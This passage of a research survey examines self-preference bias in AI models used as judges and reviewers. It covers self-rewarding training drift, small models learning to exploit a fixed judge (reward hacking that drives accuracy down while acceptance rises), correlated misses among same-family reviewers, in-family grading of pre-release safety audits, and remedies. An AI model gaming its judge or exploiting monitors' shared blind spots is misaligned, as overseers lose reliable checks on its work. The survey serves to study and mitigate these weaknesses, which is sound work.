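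The wrong answers had become more convincing to models in general, and the judge had not simply become more lenient. When Zhou had the original, untrained model judge the wrong answers, it accepted 65% of those from before training and 89% of those from after one round. Gemma 3 12B, a judge from another family, accepted 76% and 92%. This drift therefore doesn't require a judge that favors its own work. In a control run that rewarded only answers matching the key, the gap between acceptance and accuracy did not grow.

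The size of the possible gap depends on how often the model is wrong:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of right answers rejected

The gap can never exceed 1 − accuracy. When the model could reason step by step, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap was 8.6 points. Even at low accuracy, drift didn't always occur. In five runs with Gemma 3 12B as both writer and judge, acceptance rose clearly in three and did not rise in two.

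A model can also learn to exploit a separate judge that never changes. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on math problems for at least 150 steps, with a fixed judge's approval as the reward. The table shows results on 200 new problems.

| Model in training | Judge | Answers accepted: start | Step 150 | Answers correct: start | Step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
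| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 62% | 100% | 33% | 2% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 57% | 91% | 33% | 25% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 47% | 58% | 33% | 33% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78% | 99% | 61% | 43% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 78% | 61% | 61% |

The weaker judges did the most damage, but no judge produced a detectable gain in accuracy. In one solution that the 7B judge accepted, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Rewarding correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points. The smaller model showed no detectable gain even then, so the judge can't be the only reason it failed to improve.

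### Does it matter if the judge changes too?

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared a frozen judge with one that changed along with the model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to give safe answers and used GPT-5 as an outside measure of quality. To weaken the reward, they reversed some of the model's correct verdicts, which lowered its agreement with GPT-5 from 84.8% to 72.1%.

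The first round of training was the same in both versions and did little harm. Over the next two rounds, quality fell by another 12.8 points when the judge changed with the model, but by only 0.1 points when the judge stayed frozen. This comparison is the clearest measurement of the difference between a constant harm and a growing one, although the researchers introduced the errors themselves.

Without added errors, self-rewarding training improved three of the four models. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 89.9% to 92.2% in three rounds, but the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, fell from 88.6% to 45.4%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that training helps when the model's verdicts mostly agree with the outside measure and does harm when agreement falls below a threshold that varies with the model and the task.

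A frozen judge prevented most of the later damage in Zhu and colleagues' experiment but not in Wang's. One likely reason is that Zhu and colleagues reversed verdicts at random, whereas Wang's judges had consistent weaknesses that a model could learn to exploit.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why this distinction matters. Each training update combines the lessons from many questions. If the wrong labels push the model in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out. If a share ε of the labels is reversed at random, then on average:

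update with wrong labels = (1 − 2ε) × update with correct labels

With 30% of the labels wrong, the update is 40% as large as with correct labels but points the same way. When Wilson and colleagues instead reversed 30% of the labels according to a shared rule based on answer length, the update no longer pointed in the right direction. A judge that always favors its own style would presumably make the second kind of error, though they did not test self-preference.

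*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) mainly examines a different self-made reward, in which a model answers each question many times and treats its most common answer as correct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B at first improved about as fast with this reward as with an answer key. On one of the three training sets, however, its accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with the answer key kept producing gains. The model had learned to end with nearly the same answer whatever the question, which guaranteed that its answers to each question would agree.

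*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a physics problem, and received full reward both times. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports similar declines in three Qwen models trained on math problems. Comparing a model's answers to a question with its answers to a rephrased version kept training stable.

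In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it, so training favors text that is already probable under the model. If this kind of familiarity causes self-preference, the reward would build the bias into the training goal.

Repeatedly training a model on its own output doesn't seem to be enough by itself to make a bias grow. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that a model's traits rarely became stronger under such training, and that when they did, the text usually became incoherent. Preference training was a partial exception when each round continued from the previous round's model, but restarting each round from the initial model removed the effect.

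### Where tests break the loop

Scoring outputs with a test, an answer key or a proof checker keeps a model's self-preference from feeding back into its revisions or training, because persuasive writing doesn't change the result. This works only if that result is used as the verdict. In the coding tests by Pombal and colleagues, a program could check every criterion, but GPT-5 as judge still favored its own failing code.

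Many tasks are only partly checkable. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), tests determine whether a coding agent has succeeded, and the agent ranks only the successful attempts by how well it worked. A biased ranking therefore can't turn a failed patch into a success, but it can still influence how the agent learns to work. The agent's rankings agreed moderately with those of an outside model, Kimi K2.5 (an F1 score of about 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect). Agreement was somewhat lower late in training, but the agents still improved.

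A program usually can't check qualities such as tone. *Thomson* (2026) uses checkable rewards wherever possible and model judges for the rest, with experts' preferences as the standard for the judges. Those preferences give the training loop an outside reference, but only for the kinds of answers the experts have rated.

There is less evidence on open-ended tasks, and it is less alarming. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model was tested on four benchmarks, including HealthBench, and learned almost as well from its own judgments as from those of much larger models. HealthBench scores usually come from a model judge too, so they could miss a weakness that judges share. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which a model also learns to judge its own judgments. This brought its verdicts closer to those of people and GPT-4, but the gains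 slowed in later rounds.

Most of these training experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer and lasted from a few rounds to several hundred steps. Much longer runs on open-ended tasks may drift further, though this is an inference. Shafayat and colleagues observed a collapse that a 300-step test would have missed, which is a reason to take the possibility seriously.

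## How much protection does a review chain lose when models check their own kind?

In a review chain, one model produces work and one or more models check it before anyone uses it. Each added reviewer should catch some of the faults that earlier ones missed. How many depends on how often it misses faults and whether it misses the same ones as the others. Models that check their own kind can miss more faults overall and more of the same faults as other reviewers.

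### Leniency and dependence

Suppose a model produces 1,000 pieces of work, 200 of them faulty. Two reviewers check every piece, and both must approve it. Each misses 20% of the faults, and their mistakes are independent, so a fault that gets past one reviewer is no harder than average for the other to catch. The first reviewer misses 40 faults and the second misses 20% of those, so 8 get through.

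If both reviewers are lenient toward their own kind, each might miss 30% instead. The first then misses 60 faults, and the second misses 18 of those.

The reviewers may also be dependent, meaning they tend to miss the same faults. If the second reviewer misses 80% of the 60 faults the first missed, 48 get through. The table also shows the case of reviewers that are dependent but not lenient.

| | Each reviewer misses 20% | Each reviewer misses 30% |
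|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers | 8 faults pass | 18 faults pass |
| Second reviewer misses 80% of what the first missed | 32 faults pass | 48 faults pass |

Leniency alone lets 10 more faults through, and dependence alone lets 24 more through. Independent reviewers would each have to miss 40% of the faults, twice the original rate, to let through as many as dependence does.

Dependence is also harder to notice, because a developer who tests the reviewers one at a time will see that each misses 30% of the faults, but not whether they miss the same ones. In the worst case above, the second reviewer misses 48 of the 60 faults that got past the first and only 12 of the 140 that the first caught. It still misses 60 of 200 overall, as an independent reviewer would.

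Adding more reviewers of the same kind may not help much. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) models errors that no critic in a given family can detect. Applied to the worst case, this model implies that about 47 of the 200 faults are invisible to the family and that each reviewer misses about 9% of the rest. A third reviewer from the family would then catch only about 1 of the 48 faults that the first two missed. An independent reviewer that misses 30% of faults would catch about 34.

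A reviewer from another company isn't necessarily independent either, given the shared wrong answers that Kim and colleagues found across developers.

### A reviewer that is too harsh

Some models undervalue their own answers, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the comparison of 20 judges. In a review chain, the main effect is that good work gets rejected.

Suppose each fair reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of the 800 good pieces. Two independent fair reviewers would together reject 78 of them. Two harsh reviewers that each reject 15% would together reject 222. If the harsh reviewers also each miss only 10% of the faults, 2 faults would get through instead of 8. The harsh reviewers would therefore stop 6 more faults but reject 144 more good pieces.

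That trade might be a good one for code that controls a medical device, but probably not for drafts of advertising copy. Dependence between reviewers reduces the number of good pieces lost, because their rejections overlap. If both harsh reviewers rejected the same 120 good pieces, the chain would lose 120 instead of 222.

### When does a bias change the outcome?

Most chains approve or reject one piece of work at a time, but many studies of self-preference ask a judge to choose between two answers. That format produced more self-preference than rubrics in tests by Pombal and colleagues, and it doesn't show whether the judge would have approved either answer. Pairwise results therefore apply most directly to systems that generate several drafts and keep the best. For a chain that approves single items, the share of its own faulty work that a model passes is more relevant, such as GPT-5's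 38% on failed code tests. Results on self-attribution bias apply when the reviewer works in the same conversation as the writer.

Even in direct scoring, a bias matters only when it moves a score across the approval line. Suppose the line is 7 out of 10 and a reviewer adds half a point to its own family's work. A faulty piece that deserves a 3 still fails with 3.5, but one that deserves a 6.8 now passes. For this bias to raise the reviewer's miss rate from 20% to 30%, 20 of the 200 faulty pieces would have to deserve scores between 6.5 and 7.

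A small difference in review scores can produce a large difference in acceptance rates when scores cluster near the cutoff, as they did in *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The study simulated a conference in which a DeepSeek model reviewed 100 papers written by DeepSeek models and 100 human papers on the same topics. The reviewing model played three reviewers and an area chair, and a paper needed an average score of 6 for acceptance. The model-written papers averaged 6.21 and the human papers 5.94, yet 78% of the model-written papers were accepted, compared with 49% of the human ones.

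This result should make developers cautious about dismissing a bias because its average size is small. For example, the bonus of less than 0.2 points for Claude's name in *Section 4b* would hardly matter if most work scored far from the approval line, but it could change many decisions if scores clustered around that line, as they did here.

### Same-model and cross-model checks

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems in math, logic, science and general knowledge. Each model solved problems and also marked single answers as correct or incorrect. Their main measure is the improvement from keeping only the answers that the checking model accepts:

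gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

In the running example, 80% of the work is good before review. If the reviewers reject no good work, 800 of the 808 pieces that pass two fair, independent reviewers are good (99.0%), a gain of 19.0 percentage points. With lenient, dependent reviewers, 800 of the 848 pieces that pass are good (94.3%), and the gain falls to 14.3 points.

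Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains when models checked their own answers, slightly larger gains when they checked answers from models in the same family, and the largest when they checked answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their relatives, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers.

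One possible reason is that strong models have already checked their work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those by the DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The errors that remain after such a check are likely to be ones the same model can't detect, so checking again adds little.

The size of the cross-family advantage is less certain. A strong model's own answers contain few errors, which limits how much any check can improve them. When the same model checks other families, many of the answers come from weaker models and leave more room for improvement. The models were also fairly small, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

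*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports the closest test of a two-reviewer chain. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, then planted five errors in each. Claude and GPT-5.4 reviewed the finished work in new sessions, without seeing the original request. A program compared their comments with the list of 150 planted errors.

One Claude review found 56 errors. Adding a second Claude review raised the total to 64, while adding a GPT-5.4 review instead raised it to 85. Of the 94 errors the first review missed, the second Claude review also missed 86 (91%), and the GPT-5.4 review missed 65 (69%).

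The Claude reviews varied a lot, and the other two runs found only 37 and 29 errors. That explains some of the 91%, but not all of it. Even a reviewer that found only 29 of the 150 errors would have caught about 18 of those 94, not 8, if its misses had been independent of the first review's. GPT-5.4's misses also overlapped with Claude's somewhat more than they would by chance. It missed 69% of the errors Claude had missed, but only 57% of the errors overall.

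It is less clear that the improvement came from mixing models. On the 29 pieces with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, which was not a statistically significant difference. GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer for this material. It scored higher than Claude on the tutorials, but Claude scored higher on code, even though it had written the code.

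Song could not check the Claude results against the model's original output and excluded one run of a related test because its source was doubtful. The matching program looked partly for Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main run were in English, so it may have missed some correct comments. The headline pairing was among the more favorable ones. Across all runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors and Claude pairs found 30% to 43%.

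Claude planted these errors deliberately, so they did not come from its own misunderstanding of the task. The experiment therefore leaves out most cases where models repeat the same misreading, and the dependence between same-model reviewers could be greater on natural errors.

### Does an outside reviewer always help?

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 medium and hard programming problems, so the faults in the programs were natural. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's without running the code. The reviewer returned either the original program or a corrected one, and hidden tests checked whether the returned program worked.

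| Writer | Reviewer | Working drafts | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Working after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 of 33 | 6 | 98 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 26 of 33 | 5 | 104 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 3 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 13 | 96 |

GPT-5.5 fixed most of its own failing drafts, so self-review was useful. Claude fixed five more, but it was also the stronger programmer, so the difference may reflect skill more than independence.

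The results for Claude's drafts show why a reviewer shouldn't be chosen only because it comes from another company. GPT-5.5 fixed no more of Claude's failures than Claude did, and it broke 13 programs that had worked. In one case, it replaced a correct method for finding medians with one that failed. This resembles the harm a harsh reviewer does, except that these reviewers rewrote the work instead of rejecting it. The instructions required a complete program every time, which may have encouraged unnecessary changes. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer to decide first whether the draft needs changing.

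Only 10 Claude drafts failed, which is too few to estimate reliably how often Claude misses its own mistakes. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the ranking may no longer hold.

OpenAI has published figures from daily use, where the same underlying model writes and reviews code. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. The team concludes that the reviewer is similarly effective on both.

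Those percentages measure how useful people find the reviewer's comments, so they don't account for bugs the reviewer misses. OpenAI also tested the reviewer on known bugs, and it found a consistently larger share in human-written code than in Codex's. When the reviewer had less computation, its performance fell faster on model-written code. This could reflect leniency or shared mistakes, or Codex's bugs may be harder to find.

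Even the test on known bugs probably misses the worst cases of dependence. An earlier OpenAI review model flagged the bugs, and people then confirmed them. If all of the company's models overlook a certain kind of bug, the earlier model would have missed it and the test would not include it. Bugs from user reports or another company's reviewer would make a better test.

### Models that review papers

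Academic peer review is a natural place to look for leniency because conferences keep records of scores and decisions. In the simulated conference, the DeepSeek reviewer preferred DeepSeek's papers, but this may not have been self-preference, because other models preferred them too. When Li and colleagues repeated the reviews on three topics with other models, GPT-4o scored the DeepSeek papers 0.18 points higher than the human ones, and a small Gemini model scored them 0.35 points higher. The DeepSeek reviewer's own gap on those topics was 0.26 points.

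A general preference for model-written prose fits these results better. When a model reworded 40% of each human paper's text while preserving the content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Adding a reviewer from another family to the chain would not remove a preference that all the families share.

Some evidence suggests that the model-written papers did not deserve their advantage. Li and colleagues took the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps in favor of the model-written paper and had two people judge each pair without knowing who wrote what. People preferred the human paper in 57% of judgments and the model's in 33%. The sample is small, and the researchers had removed the figures and appendices from the human papers. The model-written papers also reported results that a model had predicted rather than results from real experiments, which a careful reviewer would want to know.

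Real conferences show less favoritism. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) examined more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences, using word frequencies to estimate which texts a language model had helped write. At one of the conferences, reviewers who used a model scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and model-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The 0.38-point gap looks like favoritism toward model-assisted papers.

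When Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, most of the extra leniency disappeared. The remaining difference was 0.10 points, with only weak evidence that it was not zero (p = 0.058). Model-assisted reviews were more lenient toward weak papers in general, and more of the model-assisted papers were weak. The data also can't show whether the same model helped with both a paper and its review, so they apply to models as a group, not to a particular model's preference for its own output.

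A reviewer that is lenient toward all weak work still lets faults through. Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o write complete reviews, and it gave almost every paper a 6 or 7 regardless of quality. Such a reviewer would give a chain almost no protection, even if it treated every author equally.

This may be a weakness of an older model. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), reviewing models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, though the OpenAI and Anthropic models were harsher than human reviewers on the papers chosen for talks.

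*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) describes a working review chain. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed papers written by AI systems, and the 79 papers with an average score of at least 4 went on to human experts, who did not see the models' reviews. The three models' scores had an average correlation of 0.48. This doesn't measure how much the models' errors depend on one another, because good reviewers should also agree about which papers are better. The organizers would need to know which flaws each model missed. They also can't tell how much good work the models rejected, because the human experts reviewed only the papers that advanced.

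*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) adds a further level to the chain by having models judge reviews written by models. It compared how judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored reviews by eight systems, each built on a model from one of those companies. If judges favored their own family, each should have scored that family's reviews higher than the other two judges did. Neither of the two sets of papers showed that pattern. For example, after adjustment the Google judge was 2.45 percentage points more favorable to one Gemini-based system and 1.79 points less favorable to another, though the second difference could be due to chance. The comparison can't detect a preference that all three judges share, such as the one for model-written prose that Li and colleagues found.

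### Developers that grade their own safety tests

AI developers use models to test other models for dangerous or dishonest behavior before release. An investigator model puts the new model through many simulated situations, and a judge model rates the new model's behavior. People can't read all of the resulting conversations, so a judge that overlooks certain failures could affect a decision to release the model.

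*Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's earlier audits used a version of its previous leading model as investigator and judge, so that no model graded itself. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself, and reported no evidence that Mythos Preview favored itself.

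Using the previous model avoids self-grading but keeps the judging within the family. Agreement between Opus and Mythos Preview would be evidence against leniency that only one of them has. It would be much weaker evidence against a blind spot they share, just as two lenient reviewers in the running example can agree on 48 faulty pieces.

Anthropic's separate self-preference evaluation tests how a judge reacts to a label, not how many real failures the judge overlooks, so it does not fill this gap.

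No one appears to have published figures comparing the shares of real failures that a developer's own judge and an outside model miss in a safety audit. Nor does anyone appear to have measured, for current models and natural faults, how often a second reviewer from the same family repeats the first one's misses. The 80% in the running example is therefore an assumption. It doesn't seem extreme next to Song's 91%, but that figure comes from planted errors, one writing model and uncertain records.

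A useful experiment would start with several hundred failures that people had confirmed without help from any of the models under test. Two judges from the developer's model family and one from another company would review the same transcripts separately. The researchers would report each judge's miss rate, the share of the first judge's misses that each of the others repeated, and how often each judge objected to acceptable behavior. The first two measures would separate general leniency from a tendency to miss the same failures, and the third would help identify a judge that catches more failures only because it objects more often overall.

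### The rule against judging one's own case

The law has long addressed a similar problem with the maxim *nemo judex in causa sua*, which holds that no one should be a judge in their own case. It guards against judges who stand to gain from the verdict and against the appearance of bias, so a judge may have to step aside even if nobody can show that the verdict would have been unfair.

The rule still has a purpose when a language model reviews its own code, even though the model has no fee to collect or reputation to protect. People misjudge their own work even without a material interest. Khullar and colleagues compare self-attribution bias to commitment bias, in which people keep investing in a failing plan because they started it, and to choice-supportive bias, in which people remember their past choices as better than the alternatives they rejected. A model can produce the same pattern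 without wanting anything, for instance because its earlier answer is still in the conversation and makes a favorable verdict more likely.

A model can repeat its own misreading even when its earlier answer doesn't influence it. A human judge with no stake in a case can also misunderstand it, and the legal rule against judges having a stake in their cases doesn't prevent that.

The rule works fairly well for people because the replacement judge has different experience and knowledge. A new session of the same model doesn't have the earlier conversation, which may remove the bias toward its previous answer, but it has the same training and will often misread the same request in the same way.

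## What reduces the bias?

The right remedy depends on why a judge approves bad work. If the judge is lenient toward its own text, a developer may be able to correct this by changing the prompt, adding other judges or adjusting the scores. If the judge has misunderstood the task in the same way as the author, it needs information the author lacked, such as a test result or a verdict from someone who understood the task differently.

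### Panels of different models

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote. Pombal and colleagues credit the idea to Verga and colleagues, who in 2024 proposed replacing a single judge with a jury of different models.

A majority vote limits the effect of one lenient judge. Suppose five judges review a faulty program, and each has an independent 20% chance of missing the fault. The panel passes the program about 6% of the time. If one of the judges wrote the program and misses its own faults 40% of the time, the panel's pass rate rises only to about 9%, because that judge's vote matters only when the other four are evenly split.

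Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of five models from different families. The table shows each model's self-preference ratio when it judged alone and when the panel judged its outputs.

| Panel member | Code: member alone | Code: panel | IFEval: member alone | IFEval: panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 | 1.12 | 0.97 |
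| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 1.19 |

On code, the ratio fell significantly for every member except Qwen. On IFEval, none of the individual changes was significant.

A panel with a lower ratio may be fairer than GPT-5 judging alone and still miss more of GPT-5's bugs. Judging alone, GPT-5 passed only 1.9% of unrelated models' failures, while Gemma and Maverick each passed more than half. If the panel passed 10% of unrelated models' failures, a ratio of 4.18 would mean passing about 42% of GPT-5's, compared with 38% when GPT-5 judged alone. The ratio of 4.18 also isn't clear evidence of favoritism, because four of the five members are unrelated to GPT-5 and its mistakes are unusually hard to catch.

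Pombal and colleagues analyzed all 2,497 possible panels of two to six judges, but they averaged the members' individual ratios instead of calculating the ratio of each panel's combined vote. Their analysis therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that the accuracy of a panel's members matters more than the variety of their model families. Panels with more accurate members also had higher average ratios, the opposite of what the conclusion would suggest.

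Shared errors make a panel less useful than its size implies. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their verdicts reduces random error about as much as averaging the verdicts of this many independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If we treat the five judges' agreement on failed outputs (0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on code) as a rough correlation, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges on IFEval and 3.1 on code. Adding more judges with the same overlap could not raise these numbers above about 3.2 and 6.5.

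A panel made by asking one model several times is even weaker, because its errors are likely to overlap more. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Zongyou Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that panels made by repeated sampling add little when errors are correlated.

A panel of models can also replace a preference for one model with a preference that all its members share, such as the one for model-written prose in the simulated conference. Leaving out models related to the one that wrote the text is a simple precaution against family preference, but it doesn't help with a preference the whole panel shares.

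### Splitting the verdict into parts

A judge that favors an answer's style may also overrate its other qualities, which is known as a halo effect. Yang and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the judge pick the better of two answers separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won on at least three of the five criteria won overall.

Yang and colleagues tested this on four judges that had strongly favored their own answers: LongCat-Flash-Chat, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Gemma 3 models. The bias fell by 31.5% on average, but most of the improvement came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09. The average reduction for the other three must have been between about 10% and 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall average. That is roughly 0.02 to 0.035 points, not much larger than the typical standard error of 0.022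 for a bias score. They nevertheless report a significant reduction for all four judges.

The judges still recognized clearly better answers about as well as before, but that check doesn't cover close pairs. If the new format made judges less consistent on those, their bias scores would move toward zero even if they were no fairer. The paper also describes the original format in two ways, as separate scores for each answer and as a direct comparison, so it is unclear which change produced the improvement.

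Having the judge assess each criterion separately probably helps most when it is responding to style. A judge that has misread the question will still choose its own answer on accuracy, and perhaps on relevance and logic too.

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google recommends a similar approach in its guidance on auditing model judges. A separate judge scores each criterion, such as factual accuracy or tone, so that polished writing has less influence on the other scores.

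Self-preference also varies with the evaluation criteria. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on criteria that penalize faults than on those that reward merits. It was stronger on topics such as communication and emergency referrals, and comparatively weak on whether an answer followed instructions. A developer could therefore try replacing "the answer is too long" with "the answer is under 200 words", although the study didn't test rewritten criteria.

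Pombal and colleagues also reduced self-preference on IFEval by removing criteria on which the judges often disagreed. This makes the evaluation less useful if the removed criteria measure something important. The method also keeps criteria on which every judge makes the same mistake, because the judges agree on them.

Some criteria don't need a model judge. *The Stability Trap* (2026) examined whether judges gave consistent reasons when they checked the same work repeatedly. The consistency of their reasons fell to about 19% on tasks such as counting words, even where the verdicts were stable. The paper recommends using code for anything a program can check. This removes leniency and shared misreadings from those criteria, provided the program checks the right thing.

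### Hiding the author and starting a new conversation

Removing the author's name takes almost no effort and prevents a judge from reacting to a label or a model's reputation. It can't remove bias that appears even when authorship is hidden, as in the tests where GPT-5 marked 38% of its own failures as passes. Some current models can identify a company's writing from the text alone, and rewording the text only partly disguises the author.

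Reviewing code in a new conversation removes most of the extra leniency that models show toward code from their own earlier turn, but it can't prevent the model from repeating a misreading. The reviewer needs to see the original request and any relevant files again, or it may miss that a well-written program does the wrong thing.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Chen, Wei and colleagues report the most encouraging results for step-by-step reasoning. They had judges either give a verdict immediately or reason briefly first. They also tested related models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 to write long chains of reasoning. The table shows how often each judge chose its own wrong answer over a correct one on math problems.

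| Judge | Immediate verdict | Brief reasoning | Related reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 22.8% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.3% | 21.2% | 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 19.3% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.5% | 27.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.0% | 56.2% | 34.6% |

The first two columns give the clearest evidence because they compare the same model judging the same answers. The reasoning models in the last column judged their own answers, which had different mistakes. Some of their rates are also based on very few cases. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the rate ranged from 0% to 50% depending on the opponent. Reasoning helped less on factual questions than on math and code, perhaps because a judge can redo a calculation but can't work out a fact it doesn't know.

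When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with their proxy test, reasoning no longer helped consistently. It reduced the remaining self-preference in some cases but increased it in several Qwen models, and generally increased it on MMLU.

Both results can be correct. Suppose a judge that gives immediate verdicts chooses its own wrong answers 60% of the time and other models' wrong answers 50% of the time. When it reasons first, the rates fall to 30% and 15%. The judge now makes half as many mistakes in its own favor, but the gap between the two rates has grown from 10 to 15 points. This is an improvement if the judge is used to catch errors, but it may not be if the judge is used to rank models.

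This may also explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy and self-preference ratio rose together in the IFEval tests by Pombal and colleagues. Yang and colleagues found that reasoning sometimes slightly increased the bias in their four judges, and Khullar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from a larger reasoning budget.

Reasoning is worth trying when a judge makes mistakes it could correct by working through the problem again. It is much less reliable for getting a judge to evaluate its own work as it would anyone else's.

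### Changing the judge's internal state

Activation steering adds or subtracts a pattern of numbers in a model's internal activations while the model runs. Ackerman and Panickssery used it to change Llama 3's claims of authorship, and Roytburg and colleagues applied it to self-preference itself in a 2025 paper, *Breaking the Mirror*. Pombal and colleagues cite that paper's method as a way to suppress the bias without retraining the judge. Steering requires access to the activations, so users of closed models can't apply it themselves.

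To suppress self-preference, researchers first need examples of it, and these are easy to mislabel. Roytburg and colleagues (2026) warn that remedies may target a judge's uncertainty on hard questions instead of its favoritism. If uncertainty explains 11 of the 12 undeserved wins a judge gives its own answers, a pattern based on those 12 cases may mostly represent uncertainty.

Steering could also bias a judge against its own answers. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions. Its answer is better on 70 of them, and it correctly chooses that answer 63 times. Its answer is worse on the other 30, and it wrongly chooses that answer 12 times. The judge is right on 81 questions in total. If steering cuts the 12 wrong choices to 6 but also cuts the 63 correct ones to 50, the judge is right on only 74. A good test of steering must therefore measure how often the judge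 chooses its own answer when it is better, as well as when it is worse.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

Statistical methods leave the judge alone and adjust its scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, start from Elo ratings, a system developed for chess. After each comparison, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

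The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one comparison can move the rating. For each comparison, UDA uses a small trained neural network to set K and replace the 1 or 0 with a value in between, based on how closely each answer resembles the judge's own answer to the same question. For example, if a judge picks an answer very similar to its own, the network might count the vote as 0.7 of a win.

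Zhang and colleagues trained a network to correct each judge's ratings by bringing them closer to the average of all the judges. They trained it without human labels, on 450,000 comparisons in which ten models judged one another, then tested it on 100 new prompts with human labels. Before the correction, the judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 21% below the other judges' average to 56% above it. Afterward, they ranged from 15% below to 4% above. The average correlation between each judge's ratings and human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

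A plain average of the ten uncorrected judges did even better, with a correlation of 0.89. UDA is therefore most useful when a developer can run ten judges during training but only one in daily use. These correlations cover only ten models, so the exact figures may not hold for other sets of models.

UDA's main assumption is that the judges' errors roughly cancel. Suppose one judge overrates a model by 3 points and two others underrate it by 1 and 2. Their average is right, so moving all three scores to the average removes the error. If the judges instead overrate the model by 3, 1 and 2 points, moving their scores to the average leaves all three 2 points too high. The judges then agree, which can make their shared bias harder to notice.

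Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that UDA could reinforce a bias shared by most judges, and one of their tests shows that agreement among judges can be misleading. When they removed the information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed slightly more than under the full method, but their correlation with human judgments fell to 0.51, lower than before UDA was applied.

Other methods estimate a separate bonus that each judge gives itself, as Chae and colleagues did with story elements. If these methods estimate quality only from other judges, they also depend on those judges being right on average. Human labels provide an outside reference. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a project summary from the National University of Singapore, describes a regression that uses a small set of human labels to correct each judge's errors. The regression estimated models' quality more accurately than majority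 voting and other ways of combining judges, even with the smallest set of human labels shown. The project addressed judges' errors in general, so it doesn't show how well the method removes self-preference.

### Calibrating each judge for each author

Calibration means measuring a judge's error rates on work with known correct verdicts, then using those rates to interpret its later verdicts. For a judge that approves or rejects work:

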